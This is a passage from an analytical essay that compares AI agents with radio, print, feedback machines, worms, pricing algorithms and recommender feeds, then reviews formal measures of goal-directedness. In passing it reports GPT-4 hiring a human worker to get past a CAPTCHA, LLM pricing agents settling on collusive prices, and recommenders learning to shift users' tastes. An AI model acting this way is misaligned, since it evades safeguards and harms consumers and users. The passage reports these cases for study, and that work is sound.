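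Danning criticizes the measurements because radio reception in a village does not show how many people there listened. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and at work, often on hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then came down and told people what he had heard. Danning also took reception out of Yanagizawa-Drott's model and found that the model predicted violence just as well in villages outside the sample used to fit it.

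Danning worked for an organisation that campaigns for free speech, but his point about listening is a good one. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM elsewhere, the two groups of villages would look more alike, and the study would normally understate the station's influence. Another error he suggests might not lower the estimate, because the terrain that affected the predicted signal may also have affected where families built their houses. His prediction test is weaker evidence. Differences between communes account for 72 per cent of the variation in reception, and the model already allows for them, so a real but modest effect might add little to its predictions. The figure of 51,000 is best treated as uncertain, though RTLM probably had some effect.

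The first premise depends little on whether RTLM was responsible for 10 per cent of the participants or 2 per cent, because on every account people wrote the scripts, chose the names and decided when to read them out. A passive transmitter very probably helped to cause mass murder, so the harm that AI systems cause cannot by itself make them different in kind from radio.

### Nazi radio and the witch-hunting manuals

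German radio is an even clearer test of passivity, because democratic governments controlled it first and then the Nazis did. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with and without good access to radio. While the Weimar government, the last before the dictatorship, broadcast political news favourable to itself, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in areas with access. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and the effect reversed during the campaign for the election that March. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues, reports that one month of Nazi control was enough to undo radio's earlier effect against the party. The reversal followed a change in who controlled the programmes, not a change in the technology.

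Radio helped the Nazis recruit party members while they were consolidating their dictatorship. After they established their rule, broadcasts incited people to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. But the results depended heavily on the listeners. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite effect where there had been little. Danning's objection is less serious here, because the researchers used local radio subscription figures to check how strong a signal had to be before people listened.

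The backfiring also shows a limit of broadcasting. A transmitter sends the same programme to everyone within range, so even if officials in Berlin had known which towns disliked the message, they could not have softened it for one town without softening it for its neighbours.

Harari's own example of harm through print is the witch-hunts. Between 1450 and 1750, European authorities prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. Belief in witches was already centuries old, so it cannot explain why mass trials began when they did. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) suggests that a new idea spread from place to place with instructions for acting on it. The most notorious source of both was the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", written by two Dominican friars and published by 1486,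 according to Religion News Service.

The study covers 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. It compares the dates of their first trials with the dates of new editions of witch-hunting manuals and of trials in nearby cities. Trials became more likely after new editions appeared and after neighbouring cities started holding trials. As in Rwanda, people seem to have responded both to the medium and to what others around them were doing.

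This evidence is weaker than the evidence from radio, because hills did not randomly determine which cities got the book. Printers wanted sales, and they may have reissued the *Malleus* when interest in witches was already rising. They published no new edition for about fifty years after 1520, although the worst hunts came between about 1560 and 1630. In *Witch Trials* (2018), the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ argued instead that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing how well they could protect people from witches, and that trials were most common where this competition was fiercest. The two explanations are compatible, since competing churches would have had a use for a manual. In either case, an author wrote the book, printers thought it would sell, and magistrates decided whether to act on it.

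### The press or the publisher

A printing press has no aims, but a newspaper or a propaganda ministry can have them. RTLM wanted a particular outcome and chose people to attack. It heard from its listeners, and its broadcasts became more extreme as the government lost ground to the rebels. It met at least three of the candidate criteria for a difference in kind: it responded to feedback, pursued a goal, and chose its targets and tactics. An AI agent looks very different from RTLM's transmitter, but much less different from the organisation that used it.

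"RTLM wanted" may be more than shorthand for what Nahimana and his colleagues wanted. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. They define an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations about how things should be, and can act on the two together. A company can meet this definition through its accounts, targets and decision-making procedures, without having a mind of its own in addition to those of its staff.

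Their main argument concerns what happens when a group has to be consistent. Suppose a newspaper has a rule that it prints a story if, and only if, the story is true and in the public interest. Three editors vote on a story:

| | Is it true? | Is it in the public interest? | Should we print it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editor B | Yes | No | No |
| Editor C | No | Yes | No |
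| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each editor is consistent, but the majority holds that the story is true and in the public interest and still votes against printing it. The paper could avoid this by voting only on truth and public interest and printing any story that passes both votes. It would then print a story that two of its three editors wanted to hold back. List and Pettit proved that, within a broad class of voting rules that treat all members and all questions alike, no rule can always avoid such contradictions. A group that wants to be consistent sometimes has to adopt a view that most of its members reject.

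This complicates Harari's claim at Davos that executives and shareholders make corporations' decisions for them. People cast all the votes, but most of them may oppose the result. So non-human agents of a sort were using information technology to pursue their own aims long before AI. List made the connection in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), arguing that organisations and AI systems raise similar questions about responsibility.

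Whether to compare an AI agent with a press or a publisher depends on the question. To find out whether the equipment has changed, it makes sense to compare an agent with a press, leaving out the people around each. An agent selects steps towards a goal, while a press only repeats what a compositor has set. To find out whether society faces something new, one should compare a publisher and its presses with a company and its AI agents, because people in Rwanda never faced a transmitter without its operators. Latour's argument also favours this second comparison. The same comparison is needed to test the condition that the people running an earlier technology did not already supply the property in question.

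A difference in kind is much harder to argue for when comparing whole organisations. A ministry that uses AI agents to spread propaganda has a goal, chooses targets and adapts to the response, just as Goebbels's ministry did. The ministry with AI agents may work faster and address each person separately, but a large enough staff of letter-writers could have done some of that too.

Even so, AI agents might differ from the groups that List and Pettit describe, in which people carry out every action. Somebody has to write the script and somebody has to read it into the microphone, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the intended victims. Franklin turned down some customers, and staff infighting kept Radio Rwanda largely out of action for weeks. A ministry that gave this work to AI agents would need far fewer people to cooperate. It would not necessarily get more obedience, since developers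 also train language models to refuse some requests.

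## Earlier machines that adjusted their own behaviour

A radio transmitter relies on the station's staff to respond to its audience, but some machines, including very old ones, respond on their own. In the third century BC, Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, built a clock that depended on a steady trickle of water. Water runs faster from a fuller tank, so he had to keep the water level constant. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, compares his solution to the float in a toilet cistern. The float sinks with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts it until the valve shuts. In 1788 James Watt regulated the speed of steam engines in a similar way, with two spinning metal balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up and reduced its supply of steam.

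The household thermostat works on the same principle. Suppose someone sets it to 20 °C in a room at 18 °C:

error = target − measured temperature = 20 − 18 = 2

The heater runs while the error, the target temperature minus the actual temperature, is above zero. The heat reduces the error until the heater switches off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the device's response counteracts the error. Machines like these resemble AI agents more closely than the printing press does.

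### Purpose in a torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended the idea to machines, animals and people.

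Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as reaching a particular object. They denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A person can use a gun to hit a target but can just as well fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun works. They called machines such as a torpedo that steers towards its target "intrinsically purposeful". Harari drew a similar contrast at Davos 83 years later, between an ordinary knife and one that decides what to cut.

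They also noticed that people can choose a purpose without choosing each step. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink selects the purpose, and the muscle movements follow. Most of the purposeful behaviour that interested them uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the movement along the way. A snake's strike is too fast to be corrected once it has begun. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, not where it is.

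Feedback can also make a machine's errors grow. If a machine that follows a moving light turns too far, it turns back harder to correct itself, and it may swing more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients' hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to their mouth.

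The philosopher Richard Taylor thought Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined purpose far too broadly. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that under their definition of behaviour, a motionless object "exhibits behavior" if the things around it move. His best-known counterexample was a compass needle, which swings back to north when pushed aside and so also seems to have a goal. He also doubted that anyone could identify a lifeless object's goal without tacitly relying on the goals of its maker or user.

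In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They classed a compass needle as passive, meaning that its energy comes from outside, but conceded that it was desirable to regard its motion as purposeful. This weakened their argument, because if even a compass needle has a purpose, having one does little to distinguish a torpedo.

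Ernst von Glasersfeld's essay *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) explains that the magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback device compares what it senses with an internal reference value. Two thermostats in the same room at 18 °C will behave differently if one is set to 20 °C and the other to 15 °C. But von Glasersfeld added, largely in agreement with Taylor, that the user sets the reference value in every such device, from the thermostat to the target-finding missile.

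Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics mostly objected to the word "teleological" and to judging purpose from outward behaviour alone. Both sides accepted the concept of feedback, and machines that alter what they do in response to its effects existed long before computers, so response to feedback alone can't make AI agents new. Goal-directedness in the 1943 sense can't either, since a thermostat has it, though later researchers have proposed stricter measures that grade how goal-directed a thermostat is.

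### A worm that could not learn

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, used a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to release a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without attaching itself to other software. The FBI estimates in its anniversary account, *The Morris Worm*, that the worm hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet within 24 hours. Spafford writes in *The Internet Worm Project* that it broke in through flaws in common Unix programs and disrupted connections for many days.

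Nobody directed the worm after its release. It found the addresses of other computers in files on the machines it had entered, and when one way in failed, it tried another. So it selected its own targets and chose its methods from a short list. But Morris had written every rule in advance, including one that went badly wrong.

Morris wanted only one copy of his worm on each computer, since extra copies would slow the machine down and make the worm easier to detect. According to the appeal court's 1991 ruling in his case, the worm queried each computer for an existing copy and installed itself if the reply was no. Morris feared that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely reply yes, so he had the worm install itself anyway on every seventh yes. He underestimated how often the worm would query each computer, and so many copies accumulated that computers stopped working.

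A person copying the program by hand would have seen the machines fail and stopped. The worm reacted to each answer, but nothing it encountered could change the number seven. The worm shows that a program can work unattended, spread far beyond its author's control and produce a result he didn't want, without learning anything.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing algorithms do learn. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair, which made 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation, a program stored an estimate of how profitable every price would be in the long run, 3,375 numbers in all. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried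 another at random, and then corrected the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α controls how fast the program learns, and δ controls how much future profit counts. If the old estimate is 50, the profit is 6, the best next estimate is 60, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, the new estimate is 45 + 0.1 × (6 + 54) = 51.

The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level, usually capturing between 70 and 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the rival cut its own price too, and over the next few rounds both gradually raised their prices again. This behaviour arose from a table of numbers, but human cartels keep their members in line the same way, by punishing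 a price-cutter and then forgiving it.

Critics pointed out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one round a minute, 500,000 rounds take almost a year, and real markets change sooner than that. Evidence from real petrol stations is more suggestive. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used abrupt changes in pricing patterns to infer which German stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers could not examine the software itself, so they don't know whether it had learned the same behaviour.

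Language models can do something similar without the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had programs based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market, and the prices also settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the programs' instructions affected how high the prices rose.

Managers have colluded to raise prices for centuries, but a firm could now benefit from a cartel that none of its employees had proposed or even noticed. The firm had asked the program for profit, and collusion was one way of making it. Even before AI agents, then, surprisingly simple programs could arrive at tactics that nobody had specified.

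### How a feed selects its posts

Recommender systems are the most important earlier machines that adjusted their own behaviour, because they choose what media people see, as editors used to. On a social network, they work in four stages to fill the feed, the stream of posts that a user scrolls through.

The company first picks a response it can measure, such as clicks, replies or minutes of viewing. A model then predicts how likely a given user is to respond to each available post. An essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how the model matches embeddings, which are condensed numerical summaries of the user and the content. Software ranks the posts by their predicted responses and shows the user the top ones. It then records what the user did, and engineers or automatic routines use those records to update the model.

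Twitter, now X, published some of the weights in its ranking formula in 2023. A predicted like counted for 0.5 and a predicted reply for 13.5. With only these two terms, the score is:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply)

Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a photograph of a dog and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. For an insult aimed at a political party, the chances are 4 per cent and 2 per cent. With a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the dog scores 0.05 + 0.0675 = 0.1175, and the insult scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The insult ranks higher, though the user is less than half as likely to like it. The formula does not mention insults, but it favours them because Twitter's engineers gave replies much more weight than likes, and people tend to reply to insults.

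People choose the weights and can change them. Merrill and Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. After its own researchers linked angry reactions to misinformation and other low-quality posts, the company eventually cut the weight to zero.

A feed differs from a newspaper in that it updates what it shows based on what readers click. Suppose 2 per cent of readers would click on one headline for a story and 3 per cent would click on another. An editor who cannot tell which is better, and sends each to half of 10,000 readers, gets 100 + 150 = 250 clicks. Software that first tries each headline on 500 readers gets 10 + 15 = 25 clicks, then sends the better one to the remaining 9,000 and gets another 270, for a total of about 295.

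That assumes the trial identifies the better headline. With only 500 readers each, the weaker headline would come out ahead by luck roughly one time in six, and the total would then be about 205 clicks. Over many such trials, the method still averages about 281 clicks, and the software doesn't have to interpret either headline.

People could do this too. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), the American advertiser Claude Hopkins described how he compared advertisements by counting the coupons readers sent back. His trials took weeks and found the best advertisement for a whole readership, while a feed can make a separate selection for each user on every visit. No staff of editors could do that for a billion people, though it is debatable how much of the difference is only one of quantity.

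Farrell and Shalizi point out that companies can re-estimate the models behind feeds and advertising much more cheaply than the largest language models, and so can update them more often. In this respect the older technology is more adaptable. A feed's model may change because of what its users did yesterday, so Harari's phrase about AI learning and changing by itself fits a feed better than it fits the booking assistant.

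### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari considers social media feeds an early warning. According to his *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, companies told these systems to increase engagement, and the systems discovered that hatred, fear and greed keep people on the screen. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage", he said. His main example in *Nexus* is Myanmar, where army attacks from August 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Harari argues that Facebook's algorithms could have recommended cooking lessons or sermons on compassion, but they promoted hatred.

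A United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that social media had played a significant role and that Facebook had responded slowly and ineffectively. It noted that Facebook was the internet for most users there. The mission did not claim to know how far posts had led to actual violence, and it called for an independent examination of that question.

Much of the hatred came from an organised campaign. Paul Mozur reported in the *New York Times* in 2018 that military personnel had set up pages about pop stars and other celebrities, gathered large followings, then used the pages to spread propaganda. In 2024 another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, traced 43 pages carrying anti-Rohingya material to a covert military network, whose members did much the same work as the staff of RTLM.

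The evidence that the algorithms made it worse comes mainly from *The Social Atrocity* (2022), an Amnesty International report that drew on leaked company documents. According to one document, over 70 per cent of the views of a video featuring the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu had come from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests a video to someone who has just watched another. This is good evidence that the software, and not just his followers, brought him viewers. However, it concerns a single video and dates from 2020, three years after the worst violence. Nobody has made an estimate for Myanmar like Yanagizawa-Drott's for Rwandan radio, and it would be hard to make one now because only the company could reconstruct what each user saw.

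Harari is probably right that no one at Facebook wanted the feed to promote attacks on the Rohingya. Few people there were able to notice that it did. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people who could read Burmese were reviewing flagged posts in early 2015. But activists had been warning the company for years, and after enough warnings, leaving the system unchanged was a decision. The army's campaign and the company's neglect explain much of what Harari attributes to the algorithm.

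### Experiments on feeds

Experiments can test Harari's general claim more directly than the case of Myanmar can. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. It compared the posts Twitter's algorithm picked for each user with the newest posts from the accounts the user followed. Among the political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, against 52 per cent of the newest ones, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

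So the ranking favoured hostile posts that users hadn't asked for, as Harari's account predicts. But more than half of the political posts in the unranked feed, written by people whom users had chosen to follow, were already angry. The algorithm raised that share by ten percentage points.

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers on X for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some users and up for others. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two degrees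 colder. The effect was small, but the researchers estimated that such feelings take roughly three years to change by that much in the United States.

Switching off the algorithm has produced less consistent results. In 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023).

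*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Moving the other way had no comparable effect. The paper's explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after switching to the chronological feed. Neither change measurably affected how much users disliked the other party.

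If that explanation is right, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will miss part of what it has already done. Together these studies support a modest version of Harari's claim. A system set to raise engagement can end up favouring hostile posts without being instructed to, and ranking can shift opinions somewhat. The studies don't show that feeds brought democracies to their present state, which he comes close to saying.

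### What these machines could not do

Four of the six candidate criteria describe how a system operates, and all four appear somewhere among these machines:

| | Responds to feedback | Works towards a set outcome | Selects targets or tactics | Works unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, in the 1943 sense | No | Yes |
| Worm of 1988 | Barely | By fixed rules | Both, by fixed rules | Yes |
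| Pricing algorithm | Yes | Yes | Tactics | Yes |
| Recommender system | Yes | Yes | Which posts reach whom | Yes |

Recommender systems are the strongest challenge to Harari's contrast between AI agents and earlier technologies, because they meet all four criteria and are plainly information technologies. Harari avoids the problem by counting them as AI. That is reasonable, but it means that the break with print and radio came well before ChatGPT, and that language-model agents continued a development other systems had begun.

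AI agents are still a considerable step beyond these older machines, whose designers gave each of them a narrow, fixed set of possible actions. The pricing programs could choose among 15 prices, the worm had a handful of ways to break in, and a feed could only reorder existing posts. An agent that can write text and run code can compose actions that nobody anticipated, within the limits of its tools.

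The older machines also didn't break a goal down into new ones. When the booking assistant found that Room 301 was taken, it took on the new task of finding a free room on another floor, whereas a feed's software just ranks the next set of posts. The contrast isn't sharp, though, because engineers can train a recommender on long-run results instead of single clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that such a system could learn to shift users' tastes towards whatever was easiest to satisfy. Shifting tastes in this way is at least something like an intermediate goal.

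Finally, each machine could act through only one channel. If a feed's model predicted that angrier posts would raise engagement, the feed could promote angry posts that people had already written, but it couldn't write one, email a politician to provoke him or pay a stranger to start a quarrel. GPT-4, by contrast, hired a worker through one website to get past the CAPTCHA on another.

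## How goal pursuit is defined and measured

Most people would say that GPT-4 hired the worker in order to get past the CAPTCHA, and that a thermostat switches on the heater in order to warm the room. The 1943 account of purpose treats the two cases alike. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most influential answer to the question of when such descriptions are justified. In his view, a system has a goal if assuming that it has one is a good way to predict what it will do, whether or not anyone can find the goal inside the machine.

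Dennett's intentional stance means predicting what a thing will do by treating it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, a description quoted in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper contrasts this with the physical stance, which means predicting a thing's behavior from the laws of physics and its make-up. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the currents in the chip, but it is much quicker to assume that the program is trying to win and will take an undefended queen.

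Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, even a lectern. In one of Dennett's examples, the lectern is described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. Saying that a printing press wants to copy the page likewise adds nothing once we know that a compositor has locked the type in place and a pressman is about to pull the bar. With the radio station RTLM, however, knowing the founders' aims helped to predict whose names the presenters would read out, which nobody could have predicted by studying the transmitter.

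The phrase "a good way to predict" is still vague. Since 2018, several groups of researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to define Dennett's idea mathematically.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways to describe the same behaviour. A device description lists rules that link each situation to an action. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly chooses good means to it. Newton's laws predict the exact curve of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the curve. A thermostat can be described about equally simply by the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" or the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well by itself. A device description of that network would consist mostly of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it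 wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

To put figures on this, they simulated a triangle moving through a maze that contained four coloured balloons. A device in this maze reacts only to the square in front of it and to its own last move. An agent heads for one of the balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. The researchers gave both descriptions equal odds at the start, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, becomes:

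P(agent) = probability of the path if agent ÷ (probability of the path if agent + probability of the path if device)

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path had a probability of about 12 in a million under the agent description and about 13 in a billion under the device description. Any exact path is unlikely, so both numbers are tiny, but the first is more than 900 times the second, which makes P(agent) about 0.999. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because simple reactions would hardly ever have led it there. A triangle that ran in circles was almost certainly a device. So was one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid walls.

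Another triangle moved towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The observer would classify it as a device if agents had to keep a single goal, but as an agent if they could change goals. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probability subjective.

### Acting differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is whatever links the system's situation to its action. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper defines agents this way because a method that looks only at actual behaviour could mistake a rock that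 happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe for something that is trying to stop the water. The rock would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider, so it does not count as an agent.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, but there is ice on the floor, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

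0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse enough trials to notice. A mouse that is after cheese will start going left. It will also switch sides if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips. A clockwork mouse that always runs to the right will do neither.

The same method can distinguish a system's goals from the means it uses to reach them. The experimenters could hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wanted only cheese would then have no reason to adjust for the ice. If it still did, it would have to want to reach a particular square for some other reason.

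A printing press fails this test. If readers start burning a pamphlet instead of buying it, the press keeps printing it as before, though its owner will probably choose another text. Kenton and colleagues also consider a thermostat whose heater cools the room instead of warming it. The thermostat would still switch the heater on in a cold room, so it isn't an agent either. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

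Kenton and colleagues conclude that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program isn't. After training, the program keeps acting as it learned to even if its actions start to have different effects, and only retraining would change its policy. They think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

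The booking assistant is harder to classify than the systems Kenton and colleagues had in mind. Its weights don't change either. But suppose the office alters its calendar so that the room-booking tool only sends a request to the building manager. If somebody mentions this in the instructions, or the tool's replies make it clear, the assistant may well start telling employees to wait for confirmation. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and they note that ordinary language is an easy way to inform people. Language models can now be informed the same way, so an AI agent can pass the test without its training process, at least for changes that it finds out about and handles correctly.

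Extending the test to all four cases gives these results:

| | In operation | Together with its design or training |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | No | Yes |
| Publisher with a press | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| Booking assistant | Often, if it has the information | Yes |

The press counts as an agent in the last column because Gutenberg would have built it differently if ink or metal had behaved differently. If the boundary includes the inventor, nearly everything people have made counts as an agent, so that boundary can't show that AI is new. The comparison has to use the same boundary for both technologies. Including a language model's training but leaving out the press's inventor would produce a difference that comes only from the choice of boundary.

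The wider boundary matters for recommender systems because engineers keep retraining them. Researchers proposed that a recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the clicks themselves, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if the model is trained on past clicks. If recommended posts began to affect people's opinions differently, the click data would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even if nobody intended it.

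Even the number of agents in a system can depend on how closely one looks. Some reinforcement-learning programs have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model these parts separately, since the actor picks actions the critic rates highly and the critic tries to predict accurately. They find a single agent that pursues reward when they model the program as a whole. Both descriptions are correct, much as a newspaper and its editors can all be agents. But a researcher who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward.

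### A score in nats

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure goal-directedness on a scale rather than as a yes or no. They found that Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers for the same mouse, depending on how the researcher draws the causal diagram. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's idea of prediction.

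Imagine two people forecasting what a system will do. One knows nothing about it and gives every option the same chance. The other assumes that it is pursuing a certain goal with a certain degree of skill. MEG is the advantage of the second forecast over the first:

MEG = the largest possible average of [log q(choice) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options, and q(choice) is the probability that the second forecast gave to the option the system took. The average is over what the system actually does, and if it makes several choices, their terms are added. For each level of success at the goal, from hopeless to perfect, q must be the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so that the forecast assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and that level of success. "Largest possible" means that MEG uses the level that fits the system best.

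In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. There are two options, so n = 2, and the forecast is just a probability that the mouse heads for the cheese. If the mouse does so 80 per cent of the time, the best forecast is 0.8. With natural logarithms, which give an answer in units called nats:

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

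A forecast of 0.9 would have been overconfident and scored only 0.15. A mouse that heads for the cheese every time scores log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that does so half the time scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict where the mouse will go.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense because perfect avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

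MEG measures an amount of evidence, so longer tasks can produce higher scores. A mouse that chose between two directions ten times, and went towards the cheese each time, would score 6.9 nats. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly would score 0.69 nats per decision, the same as the mouse. An AI agent that writes and runs code chooses among far more options at each step, so its total score could be much higher, but it would be on the same scale.

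Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal pursuit than reaching a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a program that moved through a grid of 40 squares towards a target while a wind blew it towards a cliff. Perfect play scored 37.8 when the target was one square, but only about 17 to 21 when it was two to four squares, because more ways of moving would have reached the larger target.

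Someone who doesn't know a system's goal can search through many possible goals and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender that might be trying to change users' preferences in some unknown way. They also prove that if a system can affect next month only through the state of things tomorrow, it must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next month. An observer can therefore look for evidence without waiting a month.

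The search works only if the observer looks at the right outcomes. Any program that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly directed at doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. The outcome has to lie further out in the world, such as whether the employee gets a room. If the system is directed at something that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low. Researchers also need to run alternative policies in the same environment, so records of the posts that Facebook showed people in Myanmar would not be enough to calculate MEG for its feed.

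### Language models that stack blocks

A mouse that misses the cheese may have little interest in it or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it by:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the system's abilities allow − random result)

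A score of 1 means full use of the system's abilities, and 0 means a result no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose a model measures single blocks well enough to reach 17 cm, but its tower is only 16.5 cm high. It gained 1.5 cm over the random average out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A less capable model that could reach only 16.5 cm would score 1 for the same tower.

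Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a harder task, they had to build two towers of nearly equal height while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them.

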